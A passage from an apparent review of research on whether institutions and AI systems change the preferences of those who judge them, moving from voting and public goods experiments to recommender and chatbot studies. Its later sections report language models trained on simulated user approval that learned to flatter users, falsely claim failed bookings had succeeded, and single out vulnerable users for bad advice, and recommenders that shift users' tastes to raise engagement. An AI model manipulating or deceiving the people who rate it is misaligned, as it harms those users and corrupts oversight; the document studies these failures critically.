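| How the player had voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of choosing the fine, because supporters cooperate more and made up 76 per cent of players in groups that chose it, but only 53 per cent of players overall. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, correct for this by weighting supporters and opponents according to their share of all voters. Applied to the table, this lowers cooperation under the chosen fine from 72 to about 63 per cent, still 13 points above the imposed fine. The method can be used outside the laboratory because it doesn't require knowing how people under an imposed rule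 would have voted. However, it assumes that group members' votes are independent of each other. In simulations where members resembled one another, it found effects that weren't there about 15 per cent of the time.

The top row needs no correction, because everyone in it voted the same way. Choosing the fine raised its supporters' cooperation by 24 points. Groups that adopted the fine by vote cooperated more than groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that difference to the fine itself, a quarter to having chosen it, and less than a tenth to the kind of people in each group. In the few groups where votes tied and luck decided the outcome, the gap was only 8 points, which could be due to chance because just 11 of these groups played under the fine.

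Choosing a rule might matter even to people who already supported it, because a successful vote reveals that others favour cooperation. With the fine in force, cooperating earns more than defecting only if the chance that one's partner also cooperates is above about 94 per cent, so a small loss of confidence is enough to make a sensible player defect. To test whether news of the votes supplies that confidence, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 students and told some of those with an imposed fine that at least two people in their group had voted for it. Supporters who heard this cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, still well below the 82 per cent among supporters whose group had chosen the fine. Learning about the votes therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the gap between supporters with a chosen fine and those with an imposed one.

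Expectations may still be part of the explanation. A group's decision to adopt a fine may signal everyone to switch to cooperation at once, even among players who know no more about the votes than others do. A second experiment, in which nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work, makes this more plausible. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei paid people to add up sets of two-digit numbers, first at a flat rate and then, in some groups, by the number of correct answers. People who had voted in the new pay scheme did no better under it than people who had it imposed on them, and the published version, *The democracy effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei 2024), again reports no significant effect. If choosing a rule made people care more about living up to it, some of that extra effort should have appeared in the sums too, although arithmetic may leave less room for effort than cooperation does.

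The votes partly reflected how well players understood the game. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to support the fine, as were those who did better in a game of strategic reasoning. 47 per cent of all players voted to keep a game in which everyone's best move was to defect. In a review of experiments on democratic institutions, Dal Bó reports new results suggesting that support for efficient rules depends on how well voters understand their situation.

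### Habits carried into the next game

If people adopt the norms of the rules they live under, they should keep following those norms for a while where the rules no longer apply. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had some players play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that made cooperation worthwhile and others play versions that didn't. Everyone then played one-shot games with strangers, with no future relationship to protect. Players from the cooperative environment were more generous, more trusting and more willing to pay to punish selfishness.

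One-shot games remove the motive to build a reputation, but in many of them players' choices still depend on what they expect others to do. In a trust game, a player hands money to a stranger partly because she expects to get some back. The dictator game is a purer test because one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so the divider gains nothing by guessing what anyone else will do.

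*From good institutions to good norms* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) reports two studies that used this game. In the first, with 707 people, those who reported living under better institutions gave more. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because trusting and generous people think better of their courts and police. In the second, 516 people played a public goods game either with or without a central authority that punished low contributors. Those who had played with the authority gave more in a later dictator game, but they were not significantly more willing to pay to punish a selfish stranger, so the two sets of experiments have different results on punishment.

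Higher giving in a dictator game is decent evidence of a changed preference, because changed expectations can't easily explain it. But players whose groups cooperated had usually earned more, and people may share more freely when they feel lucky or well treated. It is also hard to tell which group changed, since playing with unpunished free riders could make people less generous while the other group stayed the same.

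In *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation* (Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean, 2014), 346 people in Italy and Kosovo played a trust game, then a market game under randomly assigned institutions that rewarded honesty to different degrees, then a trust game again. Trust and trustworthiness both rose after exposure to the institutions that rewarded honesty more. The rise in trustworthiness is more relevant here, because the player who decides how much to send back already knows what her partner did. But every participant played the market game under some institution, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have changed without one.

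### Behaviour, beliefs and preferences measured separately

Nobody measured the preferences of the players in the Democratic AI experiments before they encountered the AI's rule. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) did this for a hand-made rule in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, and included a comparison group with no rule.

The main experiment involved 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich. Groups of four played two public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, with 20 points to spend in each. Contributions doubled and went back to the group in equal shares. A third of the students played both games freely. Another third lost their entire income from one of the games for the round if they contributed less than all 20 points to it. The rest voted in every round on the minimum contribution, which was set at the lowest of the four votes.

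The rules raised contributions both in the game they applied to and in the game without a rule. In the game without a rule, students under the imposed rule contributed an average of 3.4 points more than students who played both games without rules, and students under the voted rule contributed 3.1 points more. These spillovers were 30 to 40 per cent as large as the effects in the regulated game. They came mainly from people who would have contributed anyway but gave more. Hardly any complete free riders started to contribute.

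Before and after the 20 rounds, everyone also played single games without a rule. Each time, Engl and colleagues recorded how much each student contributed and how much she expected the others to contribute, with a bonus for an accurate and precise guess. Students also filled in a schedule of how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, knowing that the schedule might decide their actual contribution.

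The schedule comes close to measuring preferences in the way this subject requires, because it fixes what the others give and lets the student choose between the resulting outcomes. Suppose the other three give 10 points each. If she gives nothing, she ends with 35 points and they each end with 25. If she gives 10, all four end with 30. A student who writes down 10 has ranked the equal outcome above the one that pays her more, whatever she expects the others to do.

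The next table compares the first measurements, taken before the 20 rounds, with the final measurements, which all concerned a new group of strangers. The bottom row averages each student's answers over the whole schedule.

| Average, before and after | No rule | Imposed rule | Voted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 11.37 → 8.65 | 11.40 → 10.30 | 11.53 → 11.37 |
| Expected contribution of others | 11.88 → 9.78 | 11.98 → 11.74 | 11.42 → 11.96 |
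| Conditional contribution | 7.86 → 5.76 | 8.48 → 7.64 | 7.95 → 7.20 |

Engl and colleagues conclude that institutions strengthen both expectations and preferences for cooperation. This holds relative to students who had no rule, and both differences are statistically significant. But conditional contributions fell in every column, so even students who had a rule became less willing to cooperate than they were at the start. Their willingness fell less than that of students who played 20 rounds without a rule.

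Students' expectations changed at least as readily, starting before anyone had seen a contribution. Students who learned that one game had a strict minimum expected others to give 12.4 points in the unregulated game, compared with 11.3 among students without a rule, a difference close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. So part of the spillover came from how people expected the rule to affect others.

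A follow-up with 192 more students made the result less clear. In half the groups, a majority could adopt or reject the full 20-point minimum, and they adopted it in 93 per cent of rounds. These students played under almost the same rule as those who had it imposed, yet they contributed only 0.7 points more to the unregulated game than students with no rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other half had an imposed minimum that rose gradually, following the average path of the voted minimum in the main experiment. Their spillover into the unregulated game grew to about 3 points in the last ten rounds.

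Engl and colleagues infer that a rule spills over more when it tightens over time, and that having voted for the rule does not increase this effect. They can't explain why the majority-vote groups responded so little. Conditional contributions to strangers ended at 6.24 and 6.14 in the two new conditions, slightly above those of students without a rule, but neither difference was significant. The evidence for changed preferences is therefore clear in two of the four conditions with a rule and weak in the other two.

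### Support that grew without a change of heart

Among the students who voted on the minimum, support for the full 20 points rose from 28 per cent in the first round to more than 80 per cent after the tenth. The votes alone might suggest that the rule had made the students favour cooperation.

These students' contribution schedules suggest that they did not become more willing to cooperate, even though support for the strictest rule nearly tripled. Their average conditional contribution was 7.95 when they were asked about strangers at the start and 7.69 when they were later asked about the group they had just played with.

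The money students stood to earn explains their votes well enough. They earned an average of 32 points from the regulated game in the first round, when a full minimum would have guaranteed them 40. Because the lowest vote set the minimum, one cautious member could keep it low for the whole group, and students could easily see this on the screen. A growing dislike of free riders could also have changed some votes, since the schedule records how much a person would give, not how much she wants others to be forced to give, but the data can be explained without it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's players came to favor punishment in much the same way, but nobody measured their preferences before and after.

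### Preference or confusion

How far the schedules can be trusted depends on why people contribute in public goods games, which researchers have long disputed. A student who cares only about her own points should enter zero on every line. If she enters anything else, she either cares about something besides her own points or has misunderstood the game. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. Many researchers think that contributions come from a mixture of such other concerns and confusion, and some have attributed them to confusion alone.

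If confusion accounts for part of the 7.86 points that students without a rule were willing to give at first, some of the later fall is learning. Those students had watched free riders do well in two games for 20 rounds, while students with a rule saw this in only one game, and less often. Students with a rule may have kept up their conditional contributions because they were slower to notice that giving costs money, in which case the rule kept them from correcting a mistake. Engl and colleagues checked that students understood the instructions before play began, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

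Individual answers are also unsteady. Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 players and classed 21.4 per cent of the players as "switchers", who repeatedly alternate between cooperating and defecting. A single before-and-after comparison of a switcher could show a change of preference in either direction. Averages over randomly assigned groups are safer, because each condition should have about as many switchers as the others.

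Other tests of the carry-over effect have given mixed results. Peysakhovich and Rand found the effect mainly in people who relied on intuition, as one would expect of a habit. Engl and colleagues looked for the same pattern using puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, and found it in only one of their four conditions with a rule. According to *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, the students cooperated more but were not more trusting in later trust games. Two earlier studies, one by Peysakhovich and Rand and one by Cassar and colleagues, had found more trust after exposure to better institutions. What carries over from one game to the next seems to depend a good deal on how similar the games are.

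### Penalties that weaken cooperation

The rule that Engl and colleagues imposed took away all of an offender's income, so almost nobody broke it. Milder penalties can backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents a small amount for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups rose to about twice their earlier rate. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the rate stayed that high for the remaining four. The centres that never had a fine saw no such change.

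Gneezy and Rustichini took two explanations seriously. In the first, the fine turned lateness from an imposition on the teacher into a service that parents could buy, and they stopped feeling guilty about it. That would be a change in what they valued, or at least in how they saw the choice. The second needs only a change in belief. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would turn their child away. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. They still knew this after the fine ended, so its lasting effect doesn't favour either explanation.

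Economists call it crowding out when an incentive weakens people's willingness to do something unpaid, and crowding in when an incentive strengthens it. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments and found both, though crowding out was more common. They describe four ways an incentive can have these effects. It may reveal something about the person who introduced it, as the fine did in the second reading. It may suggest that a situation calls for self-interest, or offend people who dislike being controlled. It may also influence how people acquire their values over time.

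Only the last of these gives people new preferences that they would carry into other situations. The others depend on the incentive being present, or on what people have inferred from it. A designer who removes a mistaken penalty should see cooperation return if the penalty merely framed the situation badly. Removing it will do little to restore cooperation among people who have learned something from it or come to care less.

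Crowding out could also distort a vote. Suppose neighbours keep a shared garden tidy without being asked, until a new system of small fines makes them stop volunteering. A year later, they might vote by a large majority to keep the fines, because the garden would now be a mess without them. They would be right to keep the fines, even though they would have been better off if nobody had introduced them.

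### How long the effects lasted

The day-care study continued for four weeks after its rule ended, the longest such follow-up in any of these experiments, but it recorded only behaviour. The laboratory evidence covers much shorter periods, with sessions in the prisoner's dilemma experiment taking little more than half an hour. Among supporters of the fine, the advantage of having chosen it lasted through all ten remaining rounds, at between 20 and 32 percentage points. Among opponents, it appeared after a few rounds, as they met more cooperative partners, and then faded.

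The experiment by Engl and colleagues and the dictator games of Stagnaro and colleagues are the best evidence here that rules affect what people want as well as what they expect. Expectations about other players can explain both the migration towards punishment and the benefit of having chosen a fine. But Engl and colleagues took their first and last measurements of preferences in the same two-and-a-half-hour session. We don't know whether a preference that survives the switch to a new group of strangers would also last until the following week, which matters for a mechanism that will govern people for years. Finding out would require calling the same players back.

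## Simulations: systems that gain by changing the people who rate them

A simulated voter's preferences are numbers in a program, so researchers can read them before and after exposure, then run the same voter again under a different rule. But the researchers also specify how exposure changes those preferences. A simulation can therefore show that a training method will exploit a weakness in the people who rate it if they have that weakness, but not whether real people have it or how strongly.

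Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how often it correctly predicts what readers will click. Half the readers follow a single subject, and the recommender is right about them 90 per cent of the time. The other half have broad tastes, and it is right about them 60 per cent of the time, so its average is 75 per cent. Better predictions would raise that average, but it would also rise to 90 per cent if the site bored the second group until they left, or narrowed their tastes until they were as predictable as the first.

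Both of these take time. Showing dull articles to readers with broad tastes may mean fewer correct predictions today, and the gain comes weeks later. A system trained to maximise its total score over many steps can learn to trade the early loss for the later gain. A system trained on each step separately has no incentive to, because the later gain never enters its score. It may still change people by accident. If it always shows a reader whatever she is most likely to click, and reading about a subject makes her more interested in it, her tastes will narrow.

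### Incentives hidden from the learner

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training a system one step at a time reliably keeps it from pursuing such gains. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not.

In one test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so always defecting averages −0.5 points a round, while always cooperating averages 0. Cooperation represents any sacrifice that improves the program's future circumstances, such as boring a reader so that they leave. A program trained to maximize only its score in the current round should defect, so it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

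Ordinary learning programs almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but many populations failed by coming to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate did better in later rounds, so they were more likely to survive selection. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

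Something similar could happen without this technique. A company might train every version of its recommender on today's clicks alone, then keep whichever version had the most loyal users after a year. The company would have selected for the same result, even though no version had learned to plan ahead.

Another program, which used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience, failed without any selection. In three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It then credited the current move with the benefits of the earlier one.

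Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its subject, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. The model thus includes two of the four reasons approval can rise, because readers come to want different things and dissatisfied readers leave. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

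Krueger and colleagues built their model so that readers would change under any recommender. They found that training with selection could add to this change, depending on how accurate the recommender was. Among recommenders less than 60 per cent accurate, those trained with selection changed readers less than equally accurate ones trained without it.

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another program benefited from any reward it gave up. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. Recruiting new players for each cycle gave HCMD-zero a similar safeguard, but a government that keeps retraining its tax formula can't replace its citizens in this way.

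### What a penalty costs

If the incentive is hard to hide, a designer could penalise the preference changes themselves. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. At each step a user sees a list of items and tends to pick one close to her tastes. Her tastes then shift towards those she expects the site to satisfy more easily. The rule for this shift comes from Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences.

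Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random near two points on the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. A recommender trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise long-term engagement drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. A recommender that maximised engagement one step at a time did the same to a much smaller degree.

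Carroll and colleagues based the penalty on two "safe" possibilities and treated any departure from them as suspect, rather than trying to define a harmful change. In the first, the user keeps the tastes she started with. In the second, her tastes develop as they would have if the site had picked items at random, which they call a natural preference shift. They would have preferred to know how tastes develop in someone who could take in everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody has data on such a person.

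The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three ratings of the items users pick: one by their current tastes, one by their original tastes, and one by the tastes they would have developed on the random site.

| Recommender | Rated by current tastes | Rated by original tastes | Rated by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
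| One step at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender pleased users most by their current tastes, but what it led them to choose had no value by their original tastes. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The sum of the three ratings rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, so the rise is less impressive than it looks.

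A real company can't read its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. Recommenders trained on this network's predictions still did far better with the penalty (a total of 15.52) than without it (3.36). The network estimated the total without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the recommenders correctly but badly understated the harm done by the worse one, which would matter to a regulator who had set a limit on harm.

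Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, so their results don't indicate how often real recommenders do. The "safe" shifts are also open to challenge. A user's discovery of opera through a recommendation would count as a departure from both. A site that picks videos at random isn't neutral either, since it would draw users towards football if most of its videos were about football.

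### Ratings that depend on the rater

Why should those two versions of the user count, and not others? Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight possible answers in one mathematical framework. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process. At each step, a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves the world into a new state, and a single fixed function determines the reward. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the condition of the person doing the rating, written θ, which the system's actions can also change. The reward for taking action a in state s is then

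R_θ(s, a)

and different versions of the same person can give the same action different ratings. Because θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, a change in θ is not always a change in preferences.

In the main example, an AI system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Before he sees them, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. As a believer, he would rate being left alone at −100 and seeing the theories at 100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences. The totals over three steps depend on whether the original Bob or the believer does the rating.

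| Whose ratings count | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the middle row, the first theory scores −100, but each later one scores 100 because Bob now wants it. Over H steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), compared with 10 × H for leaving him alone, so influence scores higher whenever there are more than two steps. A stronger initial objection would only delay this. If Bob rated the first theory at −10,000, influence would still score higher from the 113th step.

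Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the change is permanent. If the best average rating possible after the change is higher than the best possible without it, a system that maximizes the total of the ratings people give over time will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

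Using only the final ratings is worse still, because the system then gains from influencing people even over a single step. Bob rates that step 100 if it has made him a believer, but he rates being left alone only 10 if he is unchanged. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. The objective also most closely matches a mechanism that people vote on only after exposure to it. A designer who uses such votes can't rely on short-term training to remove the incentive, because the influence comes before the vote. Democratic AI avoided the problem in training only because the virtual players' voting formula never changed.

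### Objectives that protect people too much or too little

A system that scores everything by Bob's initial ratings would leave him alone, but only if he starts out sceptical. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories. If he then loses interest, it will draw him back in, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will probably ask to remain one.

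Initial ratings can also lead a system to change someone. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that serves his ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Another option is to use the ratings people would have come to give if the system had never existed, much like the natural shifts in the recommender study. This allows people to change their minds unaided, but it fails in the poet's case too, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. A stricter version follows people's current ratings but forbids any policy that would alter how those ratings develop. Under this rule, the system may do nothing at all in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine.

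A system that looks only one step ahead and uses Bob's current ratings will not change Bob if he is a sceptic. Such a system does worse with clickbait, which gets a click now but later makes readers lose trust in the site. Planning further ahead would reduce that harm, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues say the one-step system has an incentive to influence readers, because its best action changes them. Under Krueger and colleagues' narrower definition, a system has an incentive to change people only if the change itself improves the system's score. The clickbait system gains nothing from the lost trust, so by this definition the loss is a side effect.

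The designer could also pick one version of the person and serve that one throughout. This works if she picks well, but she can't work out which to pick from the ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues show this by using Bob's figures in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once she is exercising. Many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the energetic Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the ratings and how they change can treat them differently.

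Under ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives, a policy qualifies only if every version of a person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then chooses a qualifying policy that no other improves on for one version without making things worse for another. If both versions of Bob liked being reminded about the dentist, the system could remind him, but it could never show him a conspiracy theory or nudge Diana. When the versions disagree about every available action, only inaction qualifies.

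Like Pettigrew's averaging, these comparisons assume that different versions of a person rate things on the same scale. A defender of real-time ratings might say that if becoming a believer were terrible, the original Bob should have rated it much lower. But the believer could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep exaggerating without end, like voters who misstate how strongly they feel.

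Several of the objectives also require that the system be able to do nothing. An assistant can stay silent, but a referee dividing a shared fund must choose some division. Players soon learned to stop contributing under equal sharing, so even an equal split, which may look like inaction, influences them.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Bob's case shows what an ideal optimiser would do, but an actual training run might never find that strategy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would find it in training. They took safety-trained models and repeatedly trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

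Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to win approval in harmful ways. They told users what they wanted to hear, and when a booking failed, they said it had succeeded. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them bad advice, while giving good advice to almost everyone else. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In a close vote, a mechanism that misled 2 per cent of voters in this way could win without anyone else noticing a problem.

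The remedies helped only in part. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

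These models learned to exploit how people give ratings, but the experiment did not test whether lasting changes in preferences would have worked better. Conversations were only one or two steps long, and the instructions telling each simulated user how to give feedback stayed the same throughout training. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. They ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons. They answer doubts about realism by arguing that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real people responded like the vulnerable users.

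Later work on elections suggests that approval can reward dishonesty even when the audience has no special weakness. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write campaign messages, sales pitches and social media posts for 20 simulated people with different life stories. For each candidate or product, the audience chose between two messages, and the model learned from the one the majority preferred.

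After training, one of the models won 54.9 per cent of simulated votes against its original version. The share of its campaign messages that contained disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. On social media, however, the same model gained engagement while its disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as the 55.9 per cent among simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated people can predict which of two texts real people will choose after a single reading. It provides little evidence about whether they can predict how someone will change over months of use, because nothing in the simulation changed the audience's tastes.

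Personalised systems make that longer process more concerning. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears merely to serve them.

### Limits on how preferences may develop

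Some researchers propose regulating how a person's preferences change instead of choosing which version of the person to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The system should not put her immediate wants in conflict with her goals and deeper values, or lead her to outcomes she would later regret. It should keep its influence on her preferences within a set limit, and it should not increase the factual errors on which those preferences rest. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

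The influence budget is the most precise of these. At each step, it compares the preferences expected under the system with those expected under a baseline policy. It limits both the difference at any single step and the sum of the differences across all steps.

In the earlier voting model, voters' average ideal point is 1 + 0.5x under policy x. With policy 0 as the baseline, policy 3 moves the average from 1 to 2.5. That difference of 1.5 adds up to 6 over four annual surveys, so a budget of 3 would rule out policy 3. But if the baseline is policy 2, under which the average is 2, policy 3 uses only 2 points of the budget and is allowed, while going back to policy 0 would use 4 and is forbidden. The same budget can protect the original voters or prevent a return to what they wanted, depending on the baseline.

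A budget based on averages can also miss large changes. If half the voters' ideal points rise by 2 and the other half's fall by 2, the average doesn't change, so a badly divided electorate counts as unaffected. Kanwal and Tran suggest other measures of distance for other ways of representing preferences, and comparing whole distributions of voters would detect this change.

The constraint on regret depends on how the person sees the process once it is over. Bob the believer would look back with satisfaction, so this constraint alone would allow his conversion. The budget might prevent it, and so might the rule against factual errors if the theories are false. Kanwal and Tran can therefore address Bob's case in a way that ratings alone could not, but someone must decide what counts as an error and how much influence is too much.

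They accept this, describing their five constraints as "not uniquely correct" and leaving the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance open. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They criticize ParetoUD for avoiding such decisions by allowing inaction in every case. A decision that designers state openly is at least easier to challenge than one hidden in a training objective. But the budget offers little protection if the mechanism's operator sets it, and if voters set it, the designer has to decide whether prior or exposed voters should do so.

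Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates populations in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls her towards that estimate, which always lags behind her actual values. Her values also change as she learns from her surroundings and copies her neighbours, and they vary a little at random. The danger in this model is that the assistant prevents change. The model does not reward it for changing anyone.

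A simple case has one user, no neighbours and no random variation. Her values and the assistant's estimate of them both start at 0, and then circumstances change so that the best value is 1. On her own, she closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step and reaches 0.67 after five steps. If the assistant also pulls her halfway back towards its estimate at each step, and moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards her current values, she reaches only 0.33. If it never updates its estimate, she gets stuck at about 0.29.

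Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users and circumstances change. In their model, people use an assistant more the better it matches their own values. A user and her assistant can therefore keep agreeing while both lose touch with the world around them, in which case high use and approval would be signs of the problem.

The conclusion depends on equations that Tomašev and colleagues wrote. One of them sets the best values for each moment and counts any distance from those values as a loss. Someone who stayed tolerant while her society turned intolerant would score badly in this model, and an assistant that helped her stay tolerant would look like a failure. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral duty. Even so, their case for adaptive assistants is strongest where circumstances have changed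 in ways people have good reason to accept.

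## Experiments: conversational AI judged by people whose views it has moved

Simulated users change only in the ways their programmers specify. Researchers have also had real people talk with a language model, then asked for their views on the subject discussed and on the model itself. Their opinion of the model is a form of approval from people it may have just influenced.

### A machine that drafts group statements

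*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The team included Raphael Koster, who had led the Democratic AI study. Groups of about five UK residents discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private, and the machine drafted a statement for the group to endorse.

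The machine simulates a small election to draft a statement. One language model writes 16 candidate statements based on the opinions, and a second predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that member has written. The machine combines the predicted rankings using a voting method that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In the experiments, members rated and ranked several statements produced this way and wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques to draft new statements. Members ranked these too, then chose between the old winner and the new one.

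The second model was trained on rankings that people gave after reading the statements, so a draft that persuaded its readers to agree with it would have counted as a success. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with final ratings, although in this case the influence lasts only as long as it takes to read a paragraph.

### Evidence that the statements were better

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator, gave that person some training, and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. In each round the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The same people judged both statements at the same point in the discussion, so a change in their views before they read the statements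 could not have favoured either one.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though not detectably fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. These raters are the study's closest equivalent to prior voters, but they judged the quality of the statements and did not say whether they agreed with them. The human mediators were also amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional.

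After participants critiqued a statement, they preferred the revised version to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. This could be because people tend to value something more once they have worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues tested that explanation with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the later statements came from a version of the machine that never received them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, even though they had put in the same effort either way.

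### Evidence that the group changed

Participants rated their positions on the questions before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. On average the score rose by about 8 points. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise amounts to roughly one such switch for every five group discussions.

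People's own accounts also suggest modest movement. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. They reported something other than "no change" in only 40 per cent of rounds, so in at least a quarter of all rounds people preferred the group's wording to their own even though they thought they hadn't moved. Endorsement in those rounds looks like approval of a better statement.

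When groups did move, they moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Among groups that started out divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The machine does not seem to have caused this by leaving out minority opinions, which had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements, while people in the minority made up 29 per cent of the groups.

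Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
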